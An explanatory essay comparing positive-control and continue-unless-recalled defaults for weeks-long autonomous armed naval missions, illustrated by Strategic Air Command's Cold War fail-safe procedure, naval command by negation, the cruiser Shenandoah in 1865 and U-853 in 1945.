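# Positive control and continue-unless-recalled defaults for weeks-long autonomous missions

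## Why long missions need a rule for silence

Some uncrewed ships and submarines can stay at sea for weeks, and several navies are arming them or plan to. Suppose one carrying sea mines is three weeks into a patrol, with orders to wait outside a strait and mine the approaches on day 24. It has received no message for two days. Its commanders may have nothing to add, or a ceasefire may have begun yesterday and the order to come home never arrived. The silence would be the same in either case, and there is no officer aboard to judge which is likelier from recent news or from knowing the commanders well.

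The people who send the vessel out therefore have to decide beforehand what it does when it receives nothing. If they don't, the software will still do something on day 24. The choice affects political control, which is the lawful civilian authority's power to start, change and stop the use of force, because a government can change its mind while the vessel is out of reach.

Two main defaults determine what a mission does when no message arrives. Under positive control, the mission goes past a set point or time only if it receives a go signal, an authenticated message (one whose origin the vessel can check) that permits it to proceed, once or for a further period. US Strategic Air Command applied this rule to its nuclear bombers during the Cold War. Under continue-unless-recalled, the mission continues under its original orders until it receives a recall signal, an authenticated message that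 orders it to stop or return. If day 24 comes with no message, the vessel outside the strait lays its mines under continue-unless-recalled but not under positive control.

The table below shows the possible outcomes, assuming that commanders always send a go signal if they still want the mission and a recall signal if they do not. In practice, each default needs only one of these signals. Under positive control, commanders can stay quiet if they no longer want the mission, and under continue-unless-recalled, they can stay quiet if they still want it.

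| | Message received in time | Message missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mission still wanted | Both defaults: the mission continues, correctly | Positive control: the mission stops (false abort). Continue-unless-recalled: it continues, correctly |
| Mission no longer wanted | Both defaults: the mission stops, correctly | Positive control: the mission stops, correctly. Continue-unless-recalled: it continues (false continuation) |

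The two defaults lead to different outcomes only when a message doesn't get through, and each is right in only one row of the table. Positive control can cause a false abort, where a mission that is still wanted stops because no go signal got through. Continue-unless-recalled can cause a false continuation, where a mission that is no longer wanted carries on because no recall got through. The vessel is then acting on stale intent, meaning orders that the lawful authority would no longer give. A recall that arrives an hour after the mines are in the water counts as missed. The table also assumes that every message is genuine, which may not hold if an enemy can forge one.

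The choice of default would make no difference if communications were perfect. It matters when messages fail to arrive, as they often do on a long patrol at sea, and it matters more as failures become more frequent.

### How contact is lost

Distance is the most obvious cause of silence. A vessel beyond the horizon needs a satellite link or a high-frequency radio signal that bounces off the upper atmosphere, while small drones on a land front often work within a few kilometres of their operators. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reports that Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US chief of naval operations, made this comparison in October 2026, saying that uncrewed systems may have proved themselves in Ukraine but the Pacific adds a crossing of 5,000 nautical miles.

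Radio works poorly under water because seawater conducts electricity and so absorbs radio waves. The strength of a wave falls by a factor of about 2.7 over each "skin depth", which in seawater is roughly 250 metres divided by the square root of the frequency in hertz. At 20,000 hertz, in the very low frequency band that navies use to reach submarines, the skin depth is about 1.8 metres. An antenna ten metres down then receives less than one part in 250 of the field strength just below the surface. At the frequencies of satellite links, the wave fades within about a centimetre. Very low frequencies carry little data, and transmitting on them takes an antenna far too large for a small vessel, so a submerged vehicle may be able to receive a short order but not reply, which leaves its commanders not knowing whether the order arrived.

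Sound travels through water much better than radio does, but it is slow and carries little data. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony prepared for a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) called undersea communication "notoriously difficult" and described one proposed remedy, a Chinese network that would include buoys able to switch between satellite, cellular and acoustic links. Such a network helps only where it has been installed, and installation is more plausible in the South China Sea than in mid-ocean.

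A submerged vehicle can come up and raise a mast to communicate, but then it risks detection, and any vessel that transmits gives an enemy a signal to locate. Commanders who want a vessel to stay hidden may tell it to listen only at set times and send nothing, so two days of silence might be part of the patrol plan. Silence is therefore weak evidence of trouble, and designers must also specify how long it has to last before the default applies.

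Silence can also result from jamming, which is deliberate interference that stops a message from being received, or from an ordinary breakdown, which may happen outside the vessel. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) draws on internal US Navy documents to describe a test off California in August 2025, when a global failure of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen uncrewed surface vessels adrift for almost an hour. Problems with Starlink disrupted several Navy tests, including this one. An hour is short compared with a patrol of several weeks, but the incident shows that vessels sharing a network can all lose contact at once. If a fleet of that size depends on one network, a long enough outage could cause two dozen false aborts under positive control, or put all two dozen vessels beyond recall under continue-unless-recalled.

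The owner of a network can also limit its use. Elon Musk's limits on satellite communications have led militaries to look for alternatives, according to *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026). Some uncrewed vessels take their orders from a crewed ship nearby, which an enemy can sink. Shephard raised this problem after the US Navy first sent an uncrewed surface vessel to sea with an aircraft carrier's escort group. If the crewed ship is lost, a better antenna on the uncrewed vessel would not help unless somebody else had the authority and the codes to command it.

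### Three permissions in one order

An order such as "patrol the strait and mine it on day 24" combines permission to stay at sea, permission to enter an area, and permission to use force. Each permission can have its own default. The vessel could remain on station until recalled, enter the strait only after a go signal, and lay mines only after a second signal.

It makes sense to treat patrolling, entering another state's waters and laying mines separately, because errors in each do different amounts of harm. A vessel that wrongly gives up its patrol wastes fuel and leaves a gap, which another vessel may be able to fill. A vessel that wrongly enters another state's waters may start a diplomatic crisis, though it can still turn round. If a mine sinks a ship after a ceasefire, the harm cannot be undone. Mines also stay dangerous after the vessel that laid them has left, so a recall signal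 that reaches the vessel on day 25 does not remove the mines it has already laid.

People who argue about the two defaults sometimes have different permissions in mind. Some worry that under continue-unless-recalled a machine will attack when nobody can reach it, which is an objection about permission to use force. Others object that positive control lets one broken antenna end a patrol, but their concern is permission to stay at sea. Both objections can be right about the same vessel. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, mainly covers the use of force.

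"Stop" also needs a definition for each permission. It can mean holding fire when the permission covers the use of force, or it might mean waiting outside a line on the chart when it covers movement. A vessel that loses permission to stay at sea may have to pass the enemy or cross busy shipping lanes on its way home, so stopping carries some danger too.

Under continue-unless-recalled, silence only leaves an earlier order in force. Under a third rule, silence itself helps to trigger an attack. The Soviet Perimeter system, designed to secure nuclear retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership, treated loss of contact with the high command as one of the conditions for launch.

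### Long-endurance vessels in late 2026

Public descriptions of large undersea vehicles tend to give range and speed but not time at sea. Horowitz listed range and speed for three programs: two Chinese designs about 40 metres long, the American Orca and the Australian Ghost Shark. The last column below is a rough lower estimate of time at sea, calculated as range divided by speed. A vehicle that moves slowly or rests on the seabed could stay out longer.

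| Vehicle | Length | Stated range | Stated speed | Days to cover the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese extra-extra-large designs | 40 m | 18,500 km | 37 km/h (claimed) | 21 |
| Orca (United States) | 26 m | 12,000 km | 15 km/h | 33 |
| Ghost Shark (Australia) | 12 m | 1,600 km | 13 km/h | 5 |

By this measure, Orca and the Chinese designs can patrol for several weeks, but Ghost Shark could do so only if it stayed nearly still for much of that time.

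The longest endurance claim is for a surface ship, Defiant, a 180-foot demonstrator built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with no provision for people aboard. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* says it is designed to spend up to one year at sea without human intervention. MarineLink's *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant* (2026), which relays a supplier's announcement, says up to 90 days. Neither figure is a test result. On its first open-ocean passage, in September 2025, Defiant covered more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days, and it covered another 1,000 later that month. In March 2026 it was in acceptance trials for new control software, and in late November it was still a demonstrator and was due to receive a new electrical system. DARPA describes no weapons on it.

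Ghost Shark is the closest of these vessels to being armed. The Australian Government's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025) announced an A$1.7 billion contract and listed the vehicle's missions as intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and strike, "stealthily and at long range". On 19 October 2026 the government said that its undersea vehicles' payloads will include sea mines, uncrewed aircraft and supply caches, and that finished Ghost Sharks are reaching the navy at an increasing rate (statement reprinted in Luck, 2026, *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities*). Arthur (2026), in *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads*, identified the aircraft as a swarm of Altius-600 loitering munitions, small drones that circle until they dive on a target. The government's phrase is "development and integration",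 which does not mean that any Ghost Shark has gone on patrol with live weapons.

Orca's listed missions include minelaying and direct strike, but the list doesn't show that Orca carries weapons. In mid-2025 US government auditors reported that delays might keep the Navy from making Orca a regular acquisition program, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Says Navy To Merge MUSV and LUSV Programs*. In March 2026 the Navy picked Anduril, which also makes Ghost Shark, to develop an extra-large undersea vehicle. *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the choice followed the longest demonstration yet of a vehicle in that class.

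The US Navy's plans for uncrewed surface vessels have changed quickly. In 2025 the Navy merged its large and medium types into a single program, the Modular Attack Surface Craft (Congressional Research Service, *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)*, 2026). It then cancelled that program in favor of buying production-ready medium vessels (Breaking Defense, *Navy nixes MASC program, unveils new MUSV ‘marketplace’ amid Golden Fleet push*, 2026), and ordered 30 of them in September 2026 (Trevithick, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships*, 2026). One uncrewed surface vessel has already deployed, leaving with the Theodore Roosevelt carrier group on 8 October, and the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, said, "Imagine having more guns out there" (Vincent, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, 2026). The Navy has not disclosed the vessel's model or what it carries,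 so Cao's remark is better evidence that the Navy intends to arm such vessels than that this one is armed.

Information on China's vehicles comes mostly from parades, satellite images and outside analysts. Sullivan (2026), in *Uncrewed and Undersea*, counted at least five extra-large models in service or active development. The best known is the AJX002, an 18- to 20-metre vehicle that China showed at its parade in September 2025. Horowitz estimated its range at 1,000 nautical miles or more. Janes, the defense intelligence publisher, expects it to do reconnaissance, minelaying and anti-submarine work, and possibly strike missions. Naval News' *China’s New Giant Underwater Drone Increases Naval Mine Threat Around Taiwan* describes the AJX002 as likely to carry a deep-water mine, based partly on a possible payload displayed at the same parade. Two larger designs were under test in the South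 China Sea in autumn 2025. They have room for torpedoes and mines, but it is not known whether either has carried any.

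## How Strategic Air Command's fail-safe procedure worked

In the 1950s, Soviet bombers and then Soviet missiles began to threaten the airfields of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the US Air Force that flew nuclear bombers. Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, so SAC wanted its crews in the air at the first sign of an attack. But that sign might be a false alarm, such as an airliner off course. SAC therefore needed a way to send armed bombers toward the Soviet Union on evidence too weak to justify war, and it had to decide what crews should do if they received no further orders.

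### Why the bombers had to leave early

RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), staff report R-290, contains an early definition of the solution. RAND was a research institute that worked for the Air Force, and its analysts had been studying since 1951 how SAC would fare under atomic attack. They concluded that a sensible surprise attack could prevent the United States from striking back on any large scale. The radar system then planned would give SAC's bases an average of 45 minutes between the first radar crossing and the first bombs. Part of that time would be needed to identify what the radar had found, because a raid and ordinary air traffic could be mistaken for each other.

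SAC's rules added to the delay. Its commander would not decide whether to prepare the bombers for evacuation until the head of continental air defense had declared an alert. Those alerts cost the civilian economy so much that the air defense head could declare one only on clear evidence. RAND doubted that a competent attacker would reveal any before the bombs fell.

RAND proposed separating preparatory decisions from final ones. Preparatory decisions included readying missiles, ordering take-off and sending armed bombers away from their bases. Final decisions were to strike or to fire an intercontinental missile, which nobody could recall, and RAND described their cost as "the cost of World War III". SAC could make preparatory decisions early and on poor evidence, provided that take-off did not commit the bombers to a strike. This depended on a "fail-safe procedure", in which bombers fly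 to a point chosen beforehand and then return to base unless they have received an order to continue.

The report also compared the fail-safe procedure with two alternatives. If commanders could recall the bombers but had no such procedure, ordering take-off came "close to being a final decision". If they could not recall the bombers either, it was the final decision. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist, publicly argued against the first alternative, continue-unless-recalled, in 1958.

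Under RAND's scheme, SAC would by design respond to some false alarms, because a force that never did might also miss a real attack. More drastic responses required stronger evidence. False alarms could send crews running to their aircraft fairly often, but into the air less often.

Fail-safe restrained the use of nuclear weapons, but SAC wanted it so that bombers could launch quickly. Because crews could turn back, commanders could launch on weaker evidence than they would otherwise have accepted. Similarly, a navy that trusts its uncrewed vessels to hold fire without a go signal may send more of them, and sooner, into places it would otherwise have avoided.

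### From the briefing to the turn-back point

Strategic Air Command (SAC) began keeping bombers on ground alert on 1 October 1957, according to *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991), an official SAC history. Crews stayed near their loaded aircraft and could take off within 15 minutes. About 11 percent of SAC's 1,528 bombers were on alert that year. The share reached a third in 1960 and half in July 1961.

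In March 1958, General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, told his fellow service chiefs that SAC briefed crews before launch to go home from a given point on their war-plan route if they had not received the "go" word, his name for the go signal. The State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* reproduces his message. (One web transcription dates it to 1956, which cannot be right, since White mentions an order he gave on 1 March 1958.)

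Time's 1958 article *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* described the next steps. When radar picked up unidentified shapes, SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, or a deputy would choose one of scores of emergency war plans and send the order to some or all of about 70 bases. The alert crews took off toward their targets without knowing whether the flight was a test. Each mission had its own fail-safe point along the route. SAC expected to learn on the way to that point whether the attack was real and, if it was not, to recall the bombers long before they reached it.

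If the attack was real, SAC headquarters in Nebraska would send the go signal through the Air Force's worldwide radio network to ground stations along the routes, which would pass it to each bomber that made contact. The crew then checked the order with their base command, ran several cross-checks on the message and the radio frequency in case an enemy had sent a decoy, and waited for a further order confirming the first. Normally, only the president could order an attack. If the president was unable to act, a group of senior officials in Washington could order one, and Eisenhower's administration also arranged to delegate some of this authority in advance.

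A crew that reached the fail-safe point without receiving a go signal turned back. They did not have to work out why the radio was quiet or whether a war had started.

Positive control applied only at that point, though. During the rest of the flight, a crew that heard nothing kept going.

| Stage of the flight | What the crew did on hearing nothing | Default in force |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off to the fail-safe point | Flew on toward the point | Continue-unless-recalled |
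| At the fail-safe point, with no go signal | Turned back | Positive control |
| Beyond the point, after a confirmed go signal | Flew on to the target | Continue-unless-recalled |

The first stage was fairly harmless because the second came after it, but no further stage stood between the third and the target. *Time* assured its readers that commanders could recall a bomber at any moment until it dropped its bombs, but Power was privately less confident. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a history for the Defense Department, quote his October 1957 letter saying it would be "next to impossible" to redirect the force by high-frequency radio after launch. They thought he was probably overstating his case, and he did want money for better radios. Even allowing for that, a mistaken go signal would have been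 far harder to undo than a mistaken take-off.

### How often the go signal got through

SAC tested the procedure between 15 November 1957 and 15 January 1958 under the code name Noah's Ark. It grouped the alert force's outbound routes into 12 general routes, with several ground radio stations along them, and asked each of its air forces to schedule at least six missions of one or more aircraft on every route. The crews tried to contact the stations and receive the go signal before they reached the fail-safe point, then reported to headquarters what they had received.

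Wainstein and colleagues report that 50 of 65 missions succeeded, or 77 percent. The main problems were poor crew briefing and weaknesses at the air defense and radio facilities supporting the flights. But White told his fellow chiefs that the go signal had reached 95 percent of the aircraft tested "during the past few months", and that he expected to get close to 100 percent.

The two figures may be compatible. White counted aircraft, while the other figure is for missions, and a mission with several aircraft might have failed if just one of them missed the signal. White may also have included later flights. The difference still matters. If all of the roughly 168 bombers on alert in late 1957 had launched and the president had wanted the attack, a 5 percent failure rate would have sent about 8 home by mistake, and a 23 percent rate about 39.

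White could accept some bombers turning back by mistake. He promised the chiefs that the entire force would turn back if it received no authority to proceed, but only that "a large portion" would continue if it did. Because a bomber needed that authority to continue, a broken radio could not cause an attack, though it could prevent one. White also said that launching the bombers on a false alarm would not carry "the slightest risk", but later accidents showed that he had overstated the procedure's safety.

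Both sets of results came from peacetime. In 1956 RAND had warned that even small attacks on key cities would disrupt SAC's telephone lines. SAC's high-frequency radio backup was vulnerable to attack and jamming, and hydrogen bombs would very probably black out much of it by disturbing the upper atmosphere. By March 1960 SAC had four new ground stations using single side band, a form of radio that carries speech further and more clearly, but their transmitters stood unprotected at fixed sites. The go signal was therefore most likely to fail just after a nuclear attack, the main situation in which a president would want to send it. The failures would also be clustered, rather than scattered as the peacetime rates suggest, because losing a few stations could turn back every bomber on a route.

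Turning back could also be dangerous in a real war. RAND estimated where fallout would settle after a large attack and found that many airfields would still be usable six hours later, but that choosing a safe one would require fresh information. Crews who went to a field picked before the attack would have a high chance of landing somewhere badly contaminated. A crew that turned back because the radio was dead would have to take that risk, since it could not receive new information.

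White worried that decisions took too long and that SAC had no authority to launch by itself, so on 1 March 1958 he instructed Power to launch the alert force automatically, under the fail-safe procedure, in a defense emergency. The bombers would now take off under a standing order, but the president would still decide whether they attacked.

President Dwight Eisenhower wanted more time for his part of the decision. On 3 April he asked whether bombers that reached the fail-safe point could stay in the air nearby for a while instead of going straight home, so that an order could still reach them. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, answered at a meeting in late May, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council*. He said the Joint Chiefs of Staff liked the idea, but only a small share of the force had the fuel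 because the war plan already stretched most aircraft to their maximum range. By then the procedure had a new name, "Positive Control", and the fail-safe point later became the positive control point.

### Head Start and the Red Dot orders

Bombers on ground alert were still exposed if missiles arrived with almost no warning. SAC's remedy was airborne alert, which kept some armed bombers in the air at all times. In the first trial, Head Start, B-52s from Loring Air Force Base in Maine flew a continuous circuit over Canada and Greenland from 15 September to 15 December 1958, refueling in the air. According to Burr (2010), headquarters sent the crews frequent test messages, called Foxtrot messages, that needed no answer. The bombers would stay on their circuit unless they received a Foxtrot message that was not a test, which would commit them to combat.

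The test messages made silence easier to interpret. A crew that had recently received one had good reason to think the link worked and that, if it heard no attack order, none had been sent. The crews did not reply, which kept them from giving away their positions but left headquarters unable to tell which aircraft had heard the messages.

Head Start was the first exercise with "sealed-pit" bombs, which were ready for use without anyone inserting the nuclear core. John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted the trial confined to Loring in case a crash set off a bomb's conventional explosive and scattered radioactive material. Eisenhower did not let the B-52s carry nuclear weapons until mid-October, a month into the trial. SAC reported that Head Start showed airborne alert was feasible, but Air Force leaders were skeptical and sent SAC's first report back. A second trial,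 from March to June 1959, kept five B-52s in the air at all times on 24-hour sorties. SAC had flown more than 6,000 alert sorties by 1961.

By 1964 SAC's emergency war orders were called Red Dot, and units including the 55th Strategic Reconnaissance Wing had a checklist for them. The National Security Archive has published declassified orders from that year. An Air Force film made in 1963 and 1964, apparently to answer *Dr. Strangelove* and the novel *Fail-Safe*, describes the procedure of the same period. Bombers went home unless they received a go signal. This central rule had not changed since 1958, even though SAC now had missiles, airborne alert and a flying command post. If an order came, crew members had to authenticate it and act together before they could release a weapon.

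The film left out how much the procedure depended on the crews. Don Clawson, a former B-52 pilot, wrote in a 2003 memoir that no electronic interlock stopped a crew from arming and dropping its bombs, and he was amazed in retrospect at the "total reliance on the B-52 combat crew force's integrity". On this account, positive control was an instruction that trained people obeyed, and nothing in the aircraft would have stopped them from flying past the fail-safe point and releasing their weapons without a go signal.

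### The dispute of April and May 1958

The Air Force had let the idea of the procedure become public by November 1957. In spring 1958 United Press, a news agency, carried its president's account of a SAC flight. Time called the flight imaginary and said that no SAC bomber had ever gone as far as its fail-safe point in an emergency launch. The Soviet government based a protest on the United Press account. On 18 April Arkady Sobolev, the Soviet delegate to the United Nations, wrote to the Security Council asking it to meet at once about the danger from American bombers flying toward Soviet territory with hydrogen bombs.

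Eisenhower telephoned Quarles to complain that the Defense Department had approved the press releases that led to the protest, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter*. The publicity was useful because the rule could reassure the Soviet government only if that government knew about it. But it also revealed that armed bombers would set off toward Soviet territory on uncertain warning.

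CIA's *Soviet Propaganda on the Nature of the Nuclear War Threat* (1958), an American digest of Soviet statements, lists Soviet arguments against SAC's flights. The Soviet Union might mistake a flight for a real attack, American officers might fail to recall the planes in time, somebody might start a war out of "evil intent", or a pilot might black out. The recall argument overlooked that bombers would turn back at the fail-safe point unless they received a go signal, so it applied only to bombers that had already received one. The argument about mistaken identity was stronger, because positive control was a rule for American crews that a Soviet radar operator could not observe. He would see bombers approaching, and his superiors would have to decide what to do before the bombers reached a turning point whose location the Soviets did not know.

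The Security Council voted on two proposals on 2 May, and neither passed. According to the United Nations, its first meetings on the complaint were on 21 and 29 April. The UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1958) reports that Sobolev said only an end to the flights could prevent "a spontaneous outbreak of atomic war". Henry Cabot Lodge, the US delegate, replied that the Soviet Union wanted American bombers on the ground, "where they would be sitting ducks for a surprise attack". To address the danger of error, Lodge proposed a zone of international inspection in the Arctic. Ten members voted for it, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. The Soviet draft, which called on the United States to stop the flights, received one vote in favour and nine against, with Sweden abstaining.

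Lodge and Sobolev were each describing half of RAND's problem. Lodge argued that bombers kept at home might not survive, and Sobolev argued that bombers sent out on a false alarm might start the war. An inspection zone would at least have addressed the part of the problem that positive control could not, by giving each side a better way than radar to judge the other's flights.

Quarles addressed the same worry at the meeting in late May. He said the Joint Chiefs expected no Soviet reaction to a launch under positive control, because Soviet radar would not detect it. The routes stayed clear of the Soviet early-warning system, he said, and Washington expected Soviet bombers to do the same. He admitted "a certain risk", since each side would pick up some intelligence about the other's flights. Eisenhower agreed. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, saw no need for an intelligence estimate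 of how the Soviet Union might react. This confidence had little basis. By Time's account, the United States had put alert crews into the air during the 1956 Suez crisis so that Soviet radar would detect them.

### What could still go wrong

Positive control delays the decision to attack, but the evidence may not improve in the meantime. A president who believes a false alarm can send a genuine go signal, and every cross-check in the cockpit will confirm that the signal is genuine. In 1960, a panel of Air Force and civilian consultants reviewed the command systems and thought that relying on quick reaction to warning created too great a risk of retaliating on a false alarm. It recommended command systems that could survive an attack, so that nobody would have to decide in a hurry.

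False alarms were fairly common. The Council for a Livable World, an advocacy group, lists cases in which birds were mistaken for Soviet bombers, and others in which meteor showers and radar echoes from the moon set off the new missile-warning radars in the 1960s. In 1979 an operator mistakenly sent a message that the United States was under nuclear attack, and ten fighters took off. In 1980 a faulty computer chip caused a similar alarm, and crews prepared about 100 B-52s for take-off. Positive control was only partly responsible for the harmless outcome in 1980, because people found the error while the bombers were still on the ground. The 1979 case is more like a go signal sent by mistake, because the false message came over the proper channel from someone authorized to use it. Checking its origin would not have exposed the error.

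On 24 November 1961, SAC headquarters lost its links to the North American air defense command and to the missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland at the same moment, as it would have in an attack. SAC ordered its alert crews to prepare for take-off. The alarm ended when a B-52 on airborne alert near Thule reported that the base was intact. The supposedly separate lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The political scientist Scott Sagan discusses the failure in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents in the US nuclear force. SAC had a rule for bombers that heard nothing from headquarters, but headquarters also had to interpret silence from its own sensors, and it leaned toward preparing for war. Having another source of information, in this case a crew that could see the base, did more to end the alarm than any rule.

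The procedure also depended on the crew knowing where it was. Sagan describes a nuclear-armed B-52 that took a wrong heading over the Arctic Ocean in August 1962 and came within about 300 miles of Soviet territory, though its crew had received no go signal and had no intention of attacking. A rule to turn back at a set point works only as well as the navigation, and an aircraft that strays past the point by accident looks the same on radar as one with orders to attack.

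The worst accidents happened because bombers flew with live weapons day after day, and some eventually crashed. B-52s on airborne alert went down in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, spilling radioactive debris both times, and the Air Force nearly lost a bomb off the Spanish coast. Neither crash involved a signaling problem or a crew exceeding its orders. A fleet of armed vessels waiting at sea for a go signal would be similarly exposed to collision, breakdown and capture.

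### What does not carry over to weeks at sea

SAC's bombers could reach their targets within hours of take-off. A go signal at the fail-safe point would have been based on that day's events, and a government would have had only the rest of the flight to change its mind. An uncrewed vessel that received its go signal at the fail-safe line on day 3 of a patrol and laid mines on day 24 would be acting on a three-week-old decision. Requiring a single go signal would stop the vessel from starting without permission, but it would then operate under continue-unless-recalled (the last row of the table above) for three weeks while its orders became outdated.

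The obvious fix is to ask for permission more than once. SAC's experience with bombers is of little help here, because the signal had to get through only once per flight. Even so, it failed to get through between 5 and 23 percent of the time in tests. Head Start came closest to a long mission with regular contact, but its Foxtrot messages showed that the link was working and did not renew anyone's authority to attack. In the second trial, each crew landed after 24 hours and could receive new orders face to face.

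Eisenhower's bombers could not wait at the fail-safe point because they would have run out of fuel. A vessel can stop outside a strait and listen for days with little drawback, so missing one message need not end its mission.

The other large difference is that the bombers had crews. At the fail-safe point, several trained people read the go signal, compared it with what they knew and asked for confirmation. They could have noticed an order that made no sense, such as an order to attack during an exercise that their commander had just called off. They could also have misunderstood their briefing, as some did in Noah's Ark, or ignored the rule, since no lock on the aircraft would have stopped them. Software would not forget its instructions, and a designer can make the weapon physically depend on the signal. But the software would accept any message that passed its checks, including one that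 an operator had sent by mistake.

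## What happened to forces sent out with orders to continue unless recalled

Navies have mostly sent captains to sea with orders to continue unless recalled. For most of naval history nothing else was practical, because a captain who needed new permission every few weeks could not have crossed an ocean. The U.S. Navy's *Naval Command and Control* (1995) explains that before radio, a commander at sea could not receive direction from shore or control ships beyond his line of sight.

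Radio removed that obstacle, but using it could be dangerous. In June 1944 the German submarine U-853 surfaced in mid-Atlantic to send a weather report that its headquarters required. Two Allied aircraft soon attacked it and severely wounded its captain, according to Hamilton's *A Re-evaluation of U-853's Final War Patrol within the Evolving U-Boat Operations*. German submarines rarely transmitted in the last year of the war. Warships still limit their transmissions. A U.S. Naval Institute article recommends that surface ships send messages only in prearranged windows, as submarines do, until crews treat silence as normal.

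### Command by negation

The US Navy keeps much of its captains' old independence within its battle groups through "command by negation", which allied navies call "command by veto". The senior officer at the scene, the officer in tactical command, delegates parts of the fight, such as air defense or anti-submarine warfare, to subordinates. They act without asking permission and report what they are doing, and the senior officer intervenes only to stop or change it. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Maritime Operations* (2018), the subordinate is "to take the required action without delay" while keeping the senior officer informed.

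The senior officer plans responses beforehand and delegates them because ships in a group may be far apart and an attack may leave no time for a request and an answer. The 1995 Navy publication also argues that detailed control, in which reports go up the chain and orders come down, works badly once something disrupts that flow, whereas commanders who understand the plan can carry on. Its model is Admiral Horatio Nelson, who briefed his captains thoroughly and then needed only three general tactical flag signals at Trafalgar. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply similar reasoning to strikes, which task force commanders can continue in line with their senior's intentions when communications are restricted or denied.

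Still, command by negation depends on the senior officer knowing what is going on. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre defines command by veto as delegated authority exercised "in the presence of the officer who made the delegation". If an air defense commander reports that he is about to fire and hears nothing back, he can reasonably conclude that his senior knows and doesn't object. Silence doesn't support that conclusion when an uncrewed vessel under continue-unless-recalled has sent no report for a week, because its commander lacks the information needed to veto its actions.

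The Navy now plans to write rules for delegation that cover drones as well as crewed forces. *US Navy Fighting Instructions Emphasize EMSO* (Knowles, 2026) quotes the instructions Admiral Caudle issued in February 2026, which introduce a framework for how decision rights pass down the chain and how units act when communications fail, "from an AI-enabled unmanned drone to the Carrier Strike Group". The framework is supposed to match delegated autonomy to "demonstrated situational competency". For a captain, that competency includes noticing that an old order no longer makes sense, which can be difficult even for people, as the next case shows.

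### The Shenandoah, 1865

The Confederate cruiser *Shenandoah* went to sea in October 1864 to destroy Union merchant ships, and by the following June it had reached the American whaling fleet in the Bering Sea. By then the war was over. Robert E. Lee had surrendered the main Confederate army on 9 April 1865, the remaining armies had also surrendered, and President Jefferson Davis was a prisoner.

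In June, some ten weeks after Lee's surrender, James Bulloch, the Confederate navy's agent in Britain, wrote to the ship's captain, James Waddell, directing him to "desist from any further destruction of United States property". Bulloch admitted in the letter that he did not know where the ship was. Seward included the text among the papers he sent to the American minister in London in *Mr. Seward to Mr. Adams*. James Mason, the Confederate representative in Britain, had no way to deliver the letter, so on 20 June he asked the British government to let its consuls hold copies at Nagasaki, Shanghai and Hawaii in case the ship called. The British agreed on 22 June.

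That same day, *Shenandoah* captured two whalers, one of which carried San Francisco newspapers dated up to 22 April. Emerging Civil War's *Ending The War* (2020), an extract from a history of the cruise, uses the officers' journals to show how they took the news of Lee's surrender. Lieutenant William Whittle wrote that it was false and blamed the enemy's habit of lying. The surgeon, Charles Lining, had read the published letters between Lee and Grant and asked how he could help believing it. A captured whaling captain said the war was over, but he had no document to prove it and an obvious motive to say so.

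Waddell carried on, and within a week his crew had taken 24 whalers. They spared four to carry almost 800 prisoners to San Francisco and destroyed the rest, without killing anyone. *Shenandoah* captured 38 vessels in all, according to the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *A Civil War Surrender Six Months After Appomattox* (2016). Nearly two-thirds of its captures therefore came in that week, after the war had ended.

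On 2 August, off the coast of California, the crew met a British merchant ship with newspapers only two weeks old, and this time they believed the news. Waddell disarmed the ship and sailed it to Liverpool, where he surrendered it on 6 November. He stopped because of the newspapers. Bulloch's order never reached him, so an uncrewed vessel that accepted only authenticated recall signals would have kept hunting whalers.

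Waddell later wrote to the British foreign secretary that until 2 August he had known nothing of the Confederacy's defeats or the end of its government. The Spectator doubted that the British government had cleared him on the strength of that letter. The journals partly support the magazine's doubt, because they show that his officers had read about the defeats in June, although they may not have known that their government was gone. Emerging Civil War's *Captain James Waddell of CSS Shenandoah* (2025) recounts that Charles Francis Adams, the American minister, argued that the ship had become a pirate by continuing after its crew heard of Lee's surrender. Correspondence published by the U.S. Department of State shows that the United States also demanded compensation from Britain. In 1872 an international tribunal held Britain liable for the captures that *Shenandoah* made after refitting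 at Melbourne.

One problem was that nobody still had clear authority to recall the ship. Bulloch had bought ships for a navy that no longer existed, and he acted on the advice of a diplomat whose government had collapsed. A continue-unless-recalled order needs a working government to end the mission, and a war can destroy that government while the ship is still at sea.

### The German submarines of May 1945

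Admiral Karl Dönitz, Germany's head of state after Hitler's suicide, still had a working radio service. On 4 May 1945 he ordered his submarines to stop all hostile action against Allied shipping, starting the next day. At 5:40 pm on 5 May, U-853 torpedoed the coal ship *Black Point* about two miles off Rhode Island, killing 12 of the 46 people aboard. American warships sank the submarine before dawn on 6 May, killing its whole crew. *Black Point* was the last American-flagged ship sunk by a submarine in the Atlantic, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 047* (2020).

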